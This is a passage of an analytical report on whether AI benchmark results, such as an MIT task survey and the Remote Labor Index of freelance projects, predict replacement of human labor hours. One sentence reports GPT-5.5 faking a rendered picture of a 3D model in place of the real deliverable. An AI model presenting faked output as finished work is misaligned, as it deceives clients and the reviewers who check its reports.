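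Task length grew so much because the survey's success curve is flat. Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, the scale a logistic curve uses. Each tenfold increase in duration lowers the log-odds by only 0.27, so that gain lets a model do tasks about 43 times as long with the same success rate. With the slope of 1.08 that the researchers calculated from METR's data, the same improvement would allow tasks only 2.6 times as long.

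The flat curve also makes the doubling time unstable. It fell from 3.8 months in the preliminary version to 2.7 months in July, although the estimated annual gain in success rates barely changed, from roughly 8–11 percentage points to 8–10. For this reason, the researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates. The 50% task length itself is just as unstable. In the preliminary data, raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average-worker quality cut the mid-2024 figure from about three hours to nine minutes.

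It is also doubtful whether the models did a week of work. One of the week-long examples is to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results. A person who spent a week on this would presumably talk to managers and check what the company could afford. The model wrote at most 700 words from facts in the prompt. A worker might reasonably accept this as an answer to the prompt but expect much more from a colleague who had a week.

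The survey is good evidence that models write useful answers across most kinds of office work, but much weaker evidence of how many working hours an employer could do without. The researchers caution that supplying a model with the right information may be difficult or costly in a real workplace.

### Completing paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) comes closer to testing substitution, because AI has to deliver the finished product that a client once paid for. Its 240 projects include animations, product designs, building plans and data visualizations. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers past work along with the client's instructions and files.

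The freelancers also reported how long each project took and what it cost. The mean duration was 28.9 hours, the median was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. These times are better grounded than guesses from a prompt because they describe completed work, but nobody timed the freelancers under controlled conditions, and they may have misremembered.

Three people compare each AI product with the human one and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by summer 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model in November and between 18% and 21% for the other models in its results table.

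Part of the rise up to the summer may come from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models professional design software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized the work until it improved. The trend is therefore a poor measure of progress in the models alone, but a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is too large to dismiss, and employers would benefit from the same changes in setup.

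For the three models that the Center for AI Safety tested in the summer, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects required more human hours, so a time horizon fits the results poorly. The models failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. With at most 38 successes per model, a modest slope could go undetected, and the pattern may differ for Fable 5.2.

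The hours a task takes a human explain little of the gap between AI success rates in the MIT survey and on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 was among the best models in the survey's last quarter, when success on 1.5-hour tasks was above 70%, but Mazeika and colleagues found that it passed 1.7% of projects on the Index. Based on the survey's slope, lengthening a task from 1.5 to 11.5 hours should lower success only from 70% to 65%. Nearly all of the gap must come from other differences, such as having to produce working files instead of a short text and having to match a professional.

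The share of projects an AI completes can also differ from the share of hours it replaces. Since the reported times roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the longer half of the projects should contain about 90% of the hours. An AI that passes 41% of projects would replace about 41% of the hours if success is unrelated to length, but only about 6% if it passed just the shortest 41%. The best of the first agents tested completed 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value.

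Even when AI succeeds, it is not always the cheaper choice. If a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only when it fails, a success rate of 15.8% avoids an average of $32 in fees on a $200 project. The client saves money only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than $32. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 41.3%, the break-even cost rises to $83.

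Checking the work would be hard to automate. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier AI models passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

The Index also leaves out projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, which are a large part of most salaried jobs. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models earned 65% of the available points, which still leaves work for a person to finish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, none of which met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

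### Why hours done by AI are not jobs lost

Even if AI reliably takes over hours that people used to work, an estimate of the time saved doesn't determine the effect on employment, which also depends on how much more of the product customers buy. Suppose AI lets an occupation produce 20% more per hour and prices fall accordingly. If customers then buy 10% more, the occupation needs about 8% fewer hours. If they buy 20% more, the hours stay the same, and if they buy 40% more, the hours rise by about 17%.

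Some of the saved time also goes to instructing and checking the AI, and employers can't always turn small savings into fewer staff. A company with 20 accountants might manage with 19 if each saves 5% of their week, but a company with only one still needs that person.

Which tasks AI takes over matters as much as how many. The Decoder describes two of Anthropic's examples. A travel agent who no longer plans trips is left with issuing tickets and taking payments, while a property manager who no longer does the bookkeeping can concentrate on negotiating contracts. AI might save both workers the same number of hours, but the travel agent's remaining work requires less skill and may pay less. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* cites research showing that automating part of a job can raise or lower wages, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required.

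People can also keep doing work that AI is able to do. Import AI (2026) discusses the Remote Labor Index in terms of comparative advantage, the idea that people benefit from doing the work in which their disadvantage relative to AI is smallest. That could preserve employment even as AI improves, though the remaining work might not pay well.

Robots can do far more work than they are used for. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Software is much cheaper to deploy, so the lag between capability and use should be shorter for AI agents, but estimated hours can't be used to predict how much shorter.

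### Evidence that could test a substitution forecast

The robot study also includes data that a forecast about AI needs, on how employment and wages changed in exposed jobs. Over the past 50 years, both declined more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This is some evidence that exposure affects employment and wages. But the exposed workers were also more often male, less educated and lower paid, and trade or a shift in what people buy could have hurt the same jobs.

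To test whether AI is replacing labor, researchers could publish predictions of the occupations in which AI should save the most paid time, then track employment, hours, pay, job advertisements and output in those occupations. They would need the output data to interpret a fall in employment. If software employment falls while companies ship as much software as before, AI may be replacing labor, but if software output falls too, weak demand is a likelier explanation.

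Comparing companies would be more informative than comparing occupations, because companies that employ similar workers adopt AI at different times. If AI replaces labor, hours per unit of output should fall first in the companies that adopt it first. Before adoption, employment at those companies should have followed the same path as at other companies. Researchers would also need to count new hires, since a company can shrink without dismissing anyone, and include competitors, since an adopter that gains customers may hire people while its rivals cut jobs.

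Freelance marketplaces offer a more direct way to test whether passing the Remote Labor Index predicts labor substitution. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents' early successes were concentrated in audio editing, image creation, report writing and data visualization, while agents struggled with architecture and game development. If passing the Index predicts substitution, the number of paid projects or their prices should fall first in the categories where AI passes most often. If human hours predict substitution instead, the fall should depend on how long the projects take people. Researchers could test these predictions with Upwork's records of jobs posted, hours billed and prices paid, if they also track whether clients who stop posting jobs now do the work with AI.
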